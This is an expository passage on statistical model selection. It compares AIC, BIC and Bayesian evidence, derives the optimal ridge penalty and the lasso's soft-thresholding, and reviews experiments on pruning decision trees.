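The AIC and BIC penalties per parameter can be compared with the λ in Adams's polynomial example. The example has 30 points and a noise variance of 1, so a penalty of 1 in log-likelihood equals 2/30 in average squared error. This makes λ 0.067 for AIC and 0.113 for BIC. BIC would select degree 6, and AIC is almost exactly on the border between degrees 6 and 8. Error on new data was lowest at a λ between 0.335 and 0.487, so both penalties were too low for that sample, although one set of 30 points can't show that they are too low in general.

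### Estimating one mean

The effect of penalizing parameters is easiest to see with one parameter. Suppose there are n observations with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean θ. The simple model fixes θ at 0, while the richer model estimates it with the average of the observations, x̄.

The simple model predicts 0 for a new observation, with an expected squared error of 1 + θ². The richer model predicts x̄, with an expected squared error of 1 + 1/n. The 1 in both comes from noise. Leaving the parameter out adds θ² to the error and estimating it adds 1/n, so the richer model predicts better when |θ| exceeds 1/√n, which is 0.032 at n = 1,000.

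Because θ is unknown, both criteria use x̄. Moving the mean from 0 to x̄ raises the log-likelihood by n x̄²/2. AIC includes the parameter if the increase is more than 1, which requires x̄ to exceed √(2/n), or 0.045. For BIC, x̄ must exceed √(ln n / n), or 0.083.

Suppose θ is 0.05, large enough to be worth estimating. The average x̄ varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.032, so it often lands below the thresholds. BIC omits the parameter about 85% of the time and AIC about 43%. If θ is 0 instead, BIC wrongly includes it about 1% of the time and AIC about 16%.

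The next table gives the expected squared error of each strategy at n = 1,000, beyond the unavoidable 1 and in thousandths:

| True θ | Always omit | BIC | AIC | Always estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 2.50 | 2.52 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 10.00 | 3.49 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 40.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BIC does better than AIC when the effect is absent. When the effect is small but real, BIC underfits, and at θ = 0.05 it does no better than never estimating the parameter. When the effect is large, both criteria include the parameter, so the size of the penalty hardly matters. Someone who wants to know whether θ is zero has good reason to use BIC, since it rarely includes the parameter when θ is zero. For prediction alone, AIC's smaller penalty is usually safer, because wrongly including the parameter increases the loss by at most about 0.001 on average,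 while wrongly omitting it can increase the loss by several times as much.

### Why one criterion cannot do both

A criterion is consistent if, when the true model is among the candidates, the probability of choosing it approaches 1 as data accumulate. BIC is consistent but AIC isn't, because in the example AIC includes a useless parameter 16% of the time however large n is. However, AIC has a smaller worst-case error. At the θ least favourable to each criterion, the expected extra error is about 1.65/n for AIC at any sample size, while for BIC it is 4.0/n at a thousand observations and 7.7/n at a million.

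Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable in regression. The worst-case error of any consistent criterion shrinks more slowly than the best achievable rate. Averaging the models, weighted by their Bayesian probabilities, instead of choosing one doesn't avoid the problem.

In the example with one mean, a consistent criterion must include a useless parameter less and less often as n grows, so its threshold for x̄ has to shrink more slowly than 1/√n. For large n, a true θ just below the threshold is therefore much larger than 1/√n, yet the criterion omits it about half the time. Each omission adds θ² to the expected squared error, while estimating θ would add only 1/n, and the ratio between the two increases with n.

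The true model doesn't always predict best. In *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), Ding, Tarokh and Yang simulated series in which each value depended on the ten before it. With 2,000 or 3,000 observations, the model with ten parameters predicted best. With 100 or 500, a smaller, wrong model did better, because ten parameters were too many to estimate well. In another simulation, no model with a finite number of parameters was true, and the number that predicted best kept rising with the sample size. Ding, Tarokh and Yang's *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) cites Ritei Shibata's 1980 result that in such cases AIC's predictions become as good as those of the best candidate, while BIC's do not.

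The choice between AIC and BIC seems to depend on whether one model clearly stands out at the available sample size, rather than simply on whether the true model is finite. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes an index to measure this, and reports simulations in which AIC did much better for some finite true models and BIC did much better for an infinite one. Other statisticians have looked for compromises. Grünwald and Roos describe a "switch distribution", which allows the preferred model to change as data arrive and combines "almost the best" of the two criteria. Yang's theorem rules out a method that fully combines the best of both.

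### When the evidence leads to underfitting

Unlike BIC, the full Bayesian evidence depends heavily on the prior. In the example with one mean, suppose the prior for θ is a normal distribution centred on 0. With a standard deviation of 1, the evidence favours the richer model when x̄ exceeds 0.083, the same threshold as BIC's. With a standard deviation of 10, the threshold rises to 0.107, although the estimate of θ changes by only a tenth of a percent. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it falls to 0.042, which is lower than AIC's. The penalty for the extra parameter is therefore automatic only after someone has specified how large they expect that parameter to be.

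Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is because the evidence measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas predictions come from the posterior. The log evidence is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each observation after learning from the earlier ones, with the first predicted from the prior alone. A model with a vague prior predicts the early observations very poorly, which lowers the total even if the model then learns quickly and predicts well.

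Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated this with curves made of sine and cosine waves. The true curve had nine frequencies, with smaller coefficients at higher frequencies, and they drew 100 noisy points from it. They compared a model with three frequencies to one with nine, using the same wide prior for every coefficient. By about 50 points, the larger model already predicted better. But at 100 points the log evidence was 53.8 for the small model and 28.9 for the large one, which means odds of tens of billions to one in favour of the model that underfits. The evidence continued to favour the small model until there were 297 points. When they gave the larger model a prior that made smaller coefficients more likely at higher frequencies, it did well with both few and many points. This shows that the larger model had been penalised because of its wide prior, rather than because it included more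 frequencies.

The same thing can happen with neural networks. Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 image classifiers of different widths and depths, using a standard approximation to the evidence because the exact value is infeasible to compute for networks. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate on test images. As they widened the prior, this relationship reversed, although accuracy itself changed little. The reversal is partly due to the approximation, which describes only one of the many good settings of the weights and penalises large networks heavily.

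Their partial remedy is to score the model only on later points, after it has learned from the first ones. This conditional score favoured the nine-frequency model at 100 points. It is close to testing on held-out data, but it can also fail. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, gives a simple yes/no prediction task in which one model predicts well at first because its prior suits the data, while another is closer to the truth in the long run. With too few points, the conditional score can still favour the model that predicts worse. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) takes these criticisms into account and still considers the evidence a reasonable way to choose between networks. That may be right for a well-chosen prior, but the experiment with the 25 classifiers shows how much depends on the choice of prior.

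### When the evidence leads to overfitting

The Bayesian evidence penalises only the parameters it averages over. In practice, people also choose the prior's settings to maximise the evidence, and this tuning carries no penalty. In the extreme case, a prior that puts all its weight on one overfitted curve has very high evidence, because it predicts exactly the data that occurred. This is the same problem as giving a hypothesis a short codeword after seeing the data. In a milder case, Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network to set the centre of a prior over curves and trained the network to maximise the evidence. The resulting model overfitted the training points and made confident, wrong predictions outside their range.

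Maximising the evidence usually carries little risk of overfitting when there are only two or three settings to tune, but some methods have thousands. Deep kernel learning passes the inputs through a neural network, then uses a function called a kernel to set how strongly the outputs at any two inputs should be correlated. It tunes all the network's weights by maximising the evidence. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) reports that this can overfit worse than training an ordinary network. The proposed explanation is that the complexity penalty in the evidence shrinks as data points become more correlated, so a flexible enough network makes them all correlated, whether or not that helps prediction.

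Ober and colleagues (2021) showed that once the kernel's overall scale is at its best value, the term that measures fit becomes a constant. They concluded that the complexity term mostly determines the other settings. Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who include the inventors of deep kernel learning, found a gap in this argument in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025). The best scale depends on how well the other settings fit the data, so fit still matters. If it didn't, even a simple kernel with one adjustable width would produce nearly straight lines, and in practice it doesn't. This is a good objection to the explanation of the overfitting, but it doesn't show that there was no overfitting. Wilson and colleagues accept that maximising the evidence can lead to both overfitting and underfitting.

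### When every candidate is wrong

The arguments for these penalties mostly depend on one of the candidate models being true, or at least close. If none is, the penalty can be too small even with unlimited data, as Grünwald and Langford proved for MDL and for common Bayesian methods of classification.

In Grünwald and Langford's construction, one good classifier is wrong on a random 20% of examples. There is also an endless list of bad classifiers, which are always right on "easy" examples and guess at random on "hard" ones. If 70% of examples are hard, each bad classifier has a true error of 35%, but the list is so long that one of them will guess every hard training example correctly. With 10,000 examples, finding that classifier takes a search through about 2^7,000 candidates, so identifying it takes about 7,000 bits. The good classifier has a short description, but listing its 2,000 or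 so mistakes takes about 7,200 bits, so MDL picks the bad one. More data don't help, because both totals grow in proportion and the list always contains another bad classifier that fits the larger training set perfectly. Varying the numbers can make the gap in true error approach 16 percentage points.

The MDL code assumes that a classifier is equally likely to make a mistake on every example, which isn't true here. The Occam bound doesn't need that assumption. It gives an upper limit on error of about 49% for the lucky classifier and about 21% for the good one, so a learner that minimised the bound would choose correctly. Grünwald and Langford prove that this learner's error always approaches that of the best classifier in the class. The large penalty that made it underfit in the earlier example with three candidates protects it here.

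Nobody is likely to meet this exact problem in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in ordinary linear regression. In their main experiment, the outcome depended on four predictors, and the candidate models used up to 50 predictors in one version and up to 100 in another. The models assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, but about half the data points had no noise, and the rest had noise with twice the assumed variance. At the noiseless points, every predictor and the outcome equaled zero. These points lie exactly on the true line, so one might expect them to help.

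In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments with uneven noise, where some data points had none, standard Bayesian inference put most of its weight on models with far too many predictors, predicted badly and was overconfident. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed more data with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. When the noise was even, as the models assumed, it did very well, and the additional predictors made no difference. AIC, BIC and cross-validation (repeatedly testing on held-out parts of the data) also had serious problems with uneven noise. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that a mixture of many models can assign higher probability to such data than any single model in the class. Presumably this is because the complex models' predictions match at the noiseless points and differ elsewhere, which imitates the uneven noise. This improves the likelihood but makes predictions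 of the outcome worse. They call their set-up "evilly chosen" and say that whether the effect occurs in real data needs more study.

SafeBayes raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before combining it with the prior. An η below 1 gives the data less weight, which increases the penalty on complexity relative to fit. The method chooses η by predicting each observation from the earlier ones. It scores the predictions of individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior rather than their average, because averaging can mask individual errors. In a test with polynomials and 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4, which makes the relative penalty on complexity about 2.5 times as large. SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayesian inference when the noise was uneven and only slightly worse when it was even. With few data, it tended to choose models that were too simple.

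Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, lists several other ways to set this power, most of which are meant to give accurate error margins more than good predictions. He also notes that collecting more data generally doesn't fix a wrong model, though it does reduce the influence of a poor prior.

In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's regression settings, 1/η equals the penalty strength λ. Choosing λ by maximising the evidence made the penalty far too weak. When the noise variance is fixed, SafeBayes becomes very similar to choosing λ by cross-validation. Cross-validation works here if it measures squared error, which is what the user cares about, but not if it measures log-likelihood.

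## How a penalty of adjustable strength trades one error for another

AIC and BIC add a fixed penalty for each parameter, and each parameter is either in the model or out of it. Ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced in 1970, keeps every parameter but penalizes its size, with a strength λ that the user can set to zero or any positive value. In a simple case, the expected error at every λ has an exact formula, so the point where the error stops falling and starts rising can be calculated. For Adams's polynomials, that point was read off one small data set.

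Ridge regression predicts an outcome by multiplying each of p predictors by a coefficient and adding the results. It chooses the coefficients b₁, …, b_p that minimise

sum of squared errors on the training data + λ × (b₁² + … + b_p²)

The complexity measure here is the weight norm. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the penalty pulls coefficients towards zero, which adds a small bias but may greatly reduce variance. Engineers who train neural networks call this penalty weight decay.

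### The error at every penalty strength

Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of the predictors, with true coefficients β₁, …, β_p, plus noise with variance σ². There are n observations. Each predictor has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated.

The problem then splits into p separate ones. If β̂ is the least-squares estimate of one coefficient, ridge regression picks the b that minimises n(b − β̂)² + λb². Setting the derivative to zero gives

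b = n/(n + λ) × β̂

so ridge regression multiplies every least-squares estimate by the same factor. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives the same rule with the predictors scaled differently.

The expected squared error on a new observation is σ², which no hypothesis can avoid, plus an excess equal to the sum of (b − β)² over all the coefficients. There are two sources of excess. First, the least-squares estimate is right on average, so after shrinking it falls short by λ/(n + λ) × β on average. Squaring this and summing over the coefficients gives the squared bias. Second, each least-squares estimate varies from sample to sample with variance σ²/n. Shrinking multiplies that variance by (n/(n + λ))², and there are p coefficients. Altogether,

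excess error = (λ/(n + λ))² × ‖β‖² + npσ²/(n + λ)²

where ‖β‖² is the squared length of the true coefficients, β₁² + … + β_p². Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, give a general version for correlated predictors, which reduces to this one when they are uncorrelated.

The derivative of the excess error with respect to λ is

2n(λ‖β‖² − pσ²)/(n + λ)³

It is negative while λ‖β‖² is less than pσ² and positive afterwards, so the turning point is at

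λ* = pσ²/‖β‖²

The best penalty strength, λ*, is the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient. It is larger when there is more noise or there are more predictors, and smaller when the signal is stronger.

With n = 100, p = 20, σ² = 4 and ‖β‖² = 0.8, the turning point is at λ = 80/0.8 = 100:

| λ | Factor applied to each estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
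| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.007 | 0.661 | 0.668 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.661 | 0.007 | 0.668 |
| infinite | 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |

At λ = 10, 99% of the excess is variance because the coefficients still follow the noise, so the learner overfits. At λ = 1,000, 99% is bias because the learner has shrunk away most of a real pattern. The excess is the same size in both cases, but raising λ reduces the first and lowering λ reduces the second. The curve is fairly flat near λ*, where halving or doubling λ raises the excess only from 0.40 to 0.44, so a rough estimate of λ* is usually good enough.

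If there is any noise, a small penalty always helps in this setting, because near λ = 0 the variance falls in proportion to λ while the squared bias grows only in proportion to λ². For the mean of 0.05 in the previous section, with 1,000 observations, the best ridge penalty gives an excess of 0.71 thousandths, which is lower than the excess of any strategy compared there. This comparison favors ridge regression, because calculating λ* requires knowing the true mean.

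### What changes with more data or correlated predictors

The best penalty, λ*, does not depend on the number of observations, but the same λ shrinks the coefficients less when there are more observations. With 100 observations, λ = 100 multiplies each estimate by 0.50, and with 1,000 it multiplies each by 0.91. (If the formula used average instead of total training error, the best λ would be 100/n, so it would fall as n grew, like the weight on each bit in a two-part code.) The best penalty also helps less with more data. It halved the excess with 100 observations, but with 1,000 it reduces the excess only from 0.080 to 0.073.

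Too strong a penalty becomes relatively more harmful as the number of observations grows. With 100 observations, every positive penalty in the example does at least as well as no penalty. With 1,000, any λ above about 222 does worse than no penalty, and λ = 1,000 gives an excess of 0.22, nearly three times that of plain least squares.

Real predictors are usually correlated, and ridge regression then shrinks some combinations of them more than others. For a combination whose total squared variation across the data is d², the shrinkage factor is d²/(d² + λ), so the low-variance directions shrink most. The best λ then depends on which directions the true coefficients point in. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, a 2020 paper on ridge regression, includes a simulation with 30 predictors of unequal variance in which the best λ changed with the number of observations.

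*Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves that if the coefficients are random draws with mean zero and equal variance, the best λ on average is the noise variance divided by the coefficient variance, however correlated the predictors are. For coefficients that are not random, Timmermans and Alvarez calculate the best λ by repeated substitution, starting from estimates of the noise and the coefficients. On synthetic data, their method's error was close to the lowest possible.

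### The lasso

Ridge regression makes coefficients smaller but almost never exactly zero. Robert Tibshirani's lasso, from his 1996 paper *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, can remove predictors. It penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares.

With uncorrelated predictors, the lasso picks each coefficient b to minimise n(b − β̂)² + λ|b|. If the estimate β̂ is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives b = β̂ − λ/(2n), but if that value is negative, the minimum is at b = 0. The same holds for negative estimates, with the signs reversed. The lasso therefore moves every estimate towards zero by t = λ/(2n) and sets those smaller than t in absolute value to zero, which is called soft-thresholding. With t = 0.28, an estimate of 0.90 becomes 0.62 and an estimate of 0.20 becomes 0.

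In the example, each least-squares estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2. With t = 0.28, the lasso removes a useless predictor 84% of the time, but it also removes a real effect of 0.2 about 65% of the time. It almost always keeps a strong effect of 0.9 but underestimates it by about 0.28 on average.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how the signal is distributed. The next table keeps ‖β‖² at 0.8, so the best ridge penalty gives an excess of 0.40 in every row, and it uses the best value of t for the lasso:

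| True coefficients | No penalty | Best ridge | Best lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 equal to 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 5 equal to 0.4, 15 zero | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 1 equal to 0.89, 19 zero | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The lasso does much better than ridge regression when only one predictor matters and clearly worse when they all matter a little. The two methods do equally well when about a quarter of the predictors have an effect. All three sets of coefficients are equally complex by the ridge measure. By the lasso's measure, complexity is 4 when every predictor matters and only 0.89 when one does, so the lasso suits problems in which the true coefficients are simple by that measure.

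Choosing between them can also be seen as choosing a prior. *Signal Subspaces and Sparsity* (2011) derives proportional shrinkage from a normal prior on the coefficients, and soft-thresholding from a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails. Sparsity is therefore the right assumption when there is reason to expect a few substantial effects among many negligible ones. If an outcome depends on hundreds of small influences, a lasso that keeps ten of them may be easy to interpret but will usually predict worse than ridge regression.

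Even in sparse problems, the lasso can shrink real effects too much. In the last row of the table, almost three-quarters of its error comes from the one real effect, mostly for this reason. Best-subset selection avoids this by choosing a few predictors and then fitting them without any penalty. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) finds that this can predict better than the lasso when the signal is strong relative to the noise. When the signal is weak, the lasso's shrinkage helps. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) reports that both ridge regression and the lasso then beat best-subset selection, which searches too aggressively and does not shrink the effects it finds.

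*The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) shows that when predictors are correlated, the bias in the large coefficients can also interfere with the selection of others. The lasso can then miss real effects that exceed its nominal threshold by a factor of up to about the square root of the number of large effects.

### Data sets where the best ridge penalty is zero or negative

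In genomics and chemistry there are often far more predictors than observations, and the standard approach is "to bet on sparsity" with methods such as the lasso. In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) used ridge regression to predict ten chemical measurements from the activity of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a clearly positive λ gave the lowest error on held-out rats and smaller values overfitted, as the theory above predicts. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest λ they tried was best for five of the ten measurements. For four others, the error at tiny λ was close to the lowest.

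When there are more predictors than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. As the penalty strength λ approaches zero, ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm solution, which is the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This solution also fits the noise in the training data, but on one set of measurements it predicted as well as any penalised fit tested.

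Kobak and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 64 observations. All the predictors were weakly correlated and had equal effects, and the signal had ten times the variance of the noise. With 50, 75 or 150 predictors, the best λ was positive. Beyond about 600 it was negative, and with 1,000 it was −150. A negative λ rewards large coefficients, which pushes them away from zero. When the predictors were uncorrelated, the best λ matched pσ²/‖β‖² and was always positive.

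This happens because predictors with low variance can themselves act as a penalty. Kobak and colleagues proved this for random predictors. If q random predictors, each with variance λ/q, are added to any regression problem and q is very large, any two observations have almost unrelated values on them. The minimum-norm solution can therefore use these predictors to absorb part of each training outcome. For a new observation, their contributions almost cancel out, leaving the prediction that ridge regression with penalty λ would have made without them.

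In the worked example, where n = 100 and λ* = 100, adding a million random predictors with a variance of 0.0002 each would create an implicit penalty of about 200. That is twice the best amount, and the excess error would be about 0.44. An explicit penalty of −100 would lower the total penalty to 100 and the excess error to about 0.40. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives the general rule that the best explicit penalty is pσ²/‖β‖² minus the implicit penalty.

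A negative λ in these problems isn't evidence against shrinking coefficients, because the total pressure towards small coefficients is still positive at the turning point. The data supply more of that pressure than is needed. In the rat data, a positive penalty was sometimes useless, but Kobak and colleagues didn't try negative ones there. Their evidence for a negative optimum comes from the simulation and from a test on images of handwritten digits.

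### When theory predicts a negative optimum

In Kobak and colleagues' simulation, the true coefficients pointed in the direction in which the predictors varied most, and later work has confirmed that this matters. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, analysed the limit in which the numbers of predictors and observations grow in proportion. They found that when there are more predictors than observations, the best λ is negative if the coefficients are larger in high-variance directions and there is little noise. If the coefficients are larger in low-variance directions, the best λ is positive even without noise. Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2020), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, found that with moderate noise, a penalty of zero can beat every positive one if the signal is concentrated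 in high-variance directions.

Earlier theorists missed this because they assumed that the coefficients point in a random direction, in which case the best λ is always positive. This convenient assumption is often unrealistic. Kobak and colleagues note that discarding all the low-variance directions before fitting works well on many real data sets, which suggests that most of the signal in those data sets lies in the high-variance directions.

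Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, gave three conditions that together guarantee a negative optimum:

- The noise is small.
- After the first few directions, variance drops sharply to a long tail of weak directions, which supply a large implicit penalty.
- The tail contains little of the signal.

The first condition is needed because lowering λ always increases the variance part of the error, so a negative penalty helps only when it reduces the bias part by more. Tsigler and Bartlett don't know whether their conditions are also necessary. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, found a broader condition, which can hold even when half of the signal is in the weakest direction. They also proved that the best λ is never negative when there are fewer predictors than observations and the new data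 come from the same source as the training data.

*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) studies data whose variance falls off across directions according to a power law, and shows that λ = 0 can be the unique best choice even when the labels are noisy, as long as the noise is small. Classical statistics advises against fitting the training data more closely than the noise level, but a learner that follows that advice in these problems underfits.

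If conditions change between training and use, the best λ can be negative even with few predictors. Suppose every true coefficient in the worked example doubles after training on 1,000 observations. The estimates are now about half the size they should be, and the best λ is −450. Patil and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They also tested ridge regression on handwritten digits, removing some digits from the test set but not the training set. The best λ, on their scale, fell from 1.03 with no digits removed to 0.48 without the 4s, 0 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. Nobody could have chosen those values from the training data alone, because the best λ depends on how conditions change.

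Negative penalties also have a hard limit, because the factor d²/(d² + λ) grows without bound as λ approaches −d². This happens first in the weakest direction, where the estimates are noisiest. In Kobak and colleagues' test on digits, with 64 training images and 2,000 features, the best λ was about −80 across 80 of the 100 training sets. The other 20 sets had weaker directions, and their average error rose sharply at several values between −100 and 0.

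In *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints*, Zhao (2026) proves that in a simple model with one group of strong directions and a flat tail, the implicit penalty exceeds this limit, so no stable negative λ can cancel it completely. Zhao instead fits the coefficients in many small steps with a larger negative penalty and stops before those along the weak directions grow too large. The number of steps is then a second setting to choose on held-out data. When the strong directions stand out enough from the tail, this method has far lower error in that model than any stable λ, positive or negative.

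## Penalising the size of decision trees and evolved programs

A decision tree classifies an example through a series of tests. Each internal node checks one attribute, such as whether a patient is over 60, and each leaf holds the prediction for every example that reaches it. Ridge regression can shrink a coefficient by any amount, but a tree learner either keeps a branch or cuts it, so a size penalty changes the model in jumps, as it did with the degree of Adams's polynomials. A size penalty also changes programs in jumps when an evolutionary search builds them piece by piece. In that search, the penalty can do harm even when a good large program would still score best after being penalised, because it can stop the search from finding that program.

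### Cost-complexity pruning

Leo Breiman and colleagues described the standard penalty for trees in 1984, as part of a procedure called CART. The learner minimises

training error + α × number of leaves

where α is the penalty strength, like λ in the earlier formulas.

Suppose a branch with four leaves misclassifies 1.2% of all training examples, and a single leaf in its place would misclassify 3.0%. With a penalty of α per leaf, the penalised error is 0.012 + 4α for the branch and 0.030 + α for the single leaf. The two are equal when 3α = 0.018, so the learner cuts the branch when α exceeds 0.006. With 1,000 training examples and α at 0.006, a branch must prevent at least six mistakes for each leaf it adds.

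Part of a branch may be weaker than the whole. Suppose one split inside this branch turns one leaf into two and lowers the error by only 0.3 percentage points. The learner removes that split first, once α exceeds 0.003, which leaves the branch with three leaves and an error of 1.5%. The branch's own critical value therefore rises to (0.030 − 0.015)/2 = 0.0075. CART repeatedly cuts the weakest branch and recalculates until a single leaf is left. It then chooses α by cross-validation and returns the matching tree from this sequence, as Schaffer (1993) explains in *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*.

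CART grows a large tree first and penalises leaves afterwards, and this order matters. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is true, and the four combinations are equally common. A single leaf is wrong half the time, and so is a tree that splits on only one input. A learner that penalised leaves while growing the tree would stop at a single leaf, because the first split doesn't reduce the error. Splitting on the second input as well brings the error to zero. The full four-leaf tree therefore has a lower penalised error than a single leaf as long as α, the penalty per leaf, is below 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

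Decision trees are usually grown greedily, with the learner picking whichever split looks best at the time. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) compared greedy trees with trees that a more computationally intensive search had proved optimal for their size. Under the same depth limit, the optimal trees were 1–2% more accurate on new data, and the difference did not shrink with more data. Greedy trees without a limit could be more accurate than depth-limited optimal ones, but they grew much larger. A tight limit therefore reduces accuracy partly because it stops a greedy learner from adding splits that would make up for poor early ones.

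### Do smaller trees predict better?

A pruned tree usually fits the training data worse than the full one, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. In *Exploring the Decision Forest* (1994), Murphy and Pazzani avoided this problem by comparing only trees that fit the training data perfectly. Their main target rule was "X and Y and Z, or A and B", which requires a tree with at least eight test nodes. The five yes/no attributes give 32 possible inputs. In each of 100 trials, they used a massively parallel computer to build every tree consistent with 20 of these inputs, then tested the trees on the other 12.

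On average, 377 trees had 8 nodes, about 18 of them correct, and more than 5,000 had 13. Average error rose with size from 7 nodes to 16, but not below 7. Trees with 5 nodes were more accurate than trees with 4, and trees with 7 were more accurate than trees with 6. Excluding unrepresentative training sets did not change the pattern. In a version with 31 training inputs, every tree with fewer than 8 nodes that fitted them all got the one remaining input wrong, because a tree that small cannot represent the rule.

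Even so, when Murphy and Pazzani picked two consistent trees of different sizes at random, the smaller one was better more often than the larger one. They also tested whether a larger tree is a better choice once the size of the smallest consistent tree is known. When the smallest tree had 6 nodes, a random 8-node tree beat it 56% of the time and lost 23% of the time. When the smallest had 5 nodes, no larger size was a better choice, although the true rule needs 8 nodes. For two simpler rules, with one and two relevant attributes, the smallest trees were the most accurate.

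Patrick Murphy's follow-up, *An empirical analysis of the benefit of decision tree size biases*, confirmed that the benefit of preferring small or large trees depends on how complex the target rules tend to be. Murphy and Pazzani still recommend small trees when the learner has no information about the target, because so many large trees are consistent with the training data that a general preference for large ones is unlikely to pick the right one. Keinath-Esmail and Louis make a similar argument for starting with short descriptions.

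Two years later, Webb, in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, tried the opposite of pruning on real data. He started from trees built by C4.5, a popular learner, and added branches only in regions that contained no training examples. This leaves every training prediction unchanged. In his illustration, C4.5 labels everything with A ≤ 5 as positive, because the three training examples there are positive. None of them has B above 5. Five examples elsewhere do, and all five are negative. Webb scores a label by

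(examples with that label + 1) / (all examples + 2)

which gives 4/5 for keeping the empty corner positive and 6/7 for making it negative. His program therefore adds a branch that makes it negative.

Webb tested this on 13 data sets, each split 100 times into training and test data, with both pruned and unpruned trees. The additions increased the number of nodes by about 50% in most cases. Accuracy rose significantly in 15 of the 26 comparisons and fell significantly in 2. The gains were small. On the Cleveland heart-disease data, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.4% for unpruned trees and from 74.1% to 74.8% for pruned ones. Both losses were on one thyroid data set, where accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.46%.

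This is good evidence against the claim that, of two trees with identical training predictions, the one with fewer nodes will usually predict better. It is weaker evidence about simplicity in general, because node count may be the wrong measure. *Generalization in decision trees and DNF* points out that a large tree can be simple in effect if a few of its leaves handle most of the examples, and derives error bounds from how the training examples spread over the leaves. No training example reaches the leaves Webb added, so they would barely change a measure of that kind. *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction* (2001) responds similarly to the whole series of experiments. It measures simplicity by the length of a coded message instead of the number of nodes, and reports empirical support for the razor on that measure.

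Webb doesn't object to pruning, and his results support it. C4.5 prunes using error estimates instead of α, but the effect on size is similar. On credit data, pruning cut the average tree from 118 nodes to 51 and raised accuracy from 82.2% to 84.1%. Webb's additions to the pruned trees then raised accuracy to 84.6% and the average size to 78 nodes. Pruning alone raised accuracy on nine of the 13 data sets and lowered it on one.

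### When pruning makes predictions worse

Schaffer argued that such successes reflect the problems people choose. He used five yes/no attributes, 50 training examples and labels that were wrong 10% of the time. One learner kept the full tree, while the other pruned it with a method closely based on CART. The table covers 25 trials for each target rule and gives average accuracies only for the trials in which the two trees differed in accuracy:

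| True rule | Trials that differed | Pruning better in | Accuracy, pruning allowed | Accuracy, full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute 1 | 18 | 18 | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| Attribute 1, or both 2 and 3 | 17 | 16 | 85.4% | 79.6% |
| An odd number of attributes are true | 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| A new random rule in each trial | 5 | 1 | 74.5% | 79.0% |

Five trials are too few to show much, but the pattern in the last two rows persisted when Schaffer added noise. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the full tree was better in all 17 trials where the results differed for the odd-number rule, and in 12 of 13 for random rules. More noise gave pruning more chances to do harm in these experiments, although people often recommend pruning as a remedy for noisy labels.

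The reason is easiest to see when every rule is equally likely, because the label of one input then gives no information about the label of any other. The best prediction for an input is the label that appeared with it most often in training, and pruning replaces that with a majority vote among unrelated inputs. This argument holds for any number of attributes and examples, but the size of the loss in Schaffer's experiments was partly due to their small scale. Fifty random draws cover about 80% of the 32 possible inputs, so most test cases had already appeared in training. On unseen inputs neither tree does better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply, so pruning does much less harm when new cases rarely repeat old ones.

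Schaffer also showed that the outcome depends on how the data is described, just as code length depends on the code. If an attribute records whether the number of true answers is odd, the third rule becomes as simple as the first. When he relabelled the 32 inputs at random, the rule "attribute 1" became complicated, and the full tree won all seven trials that differed.

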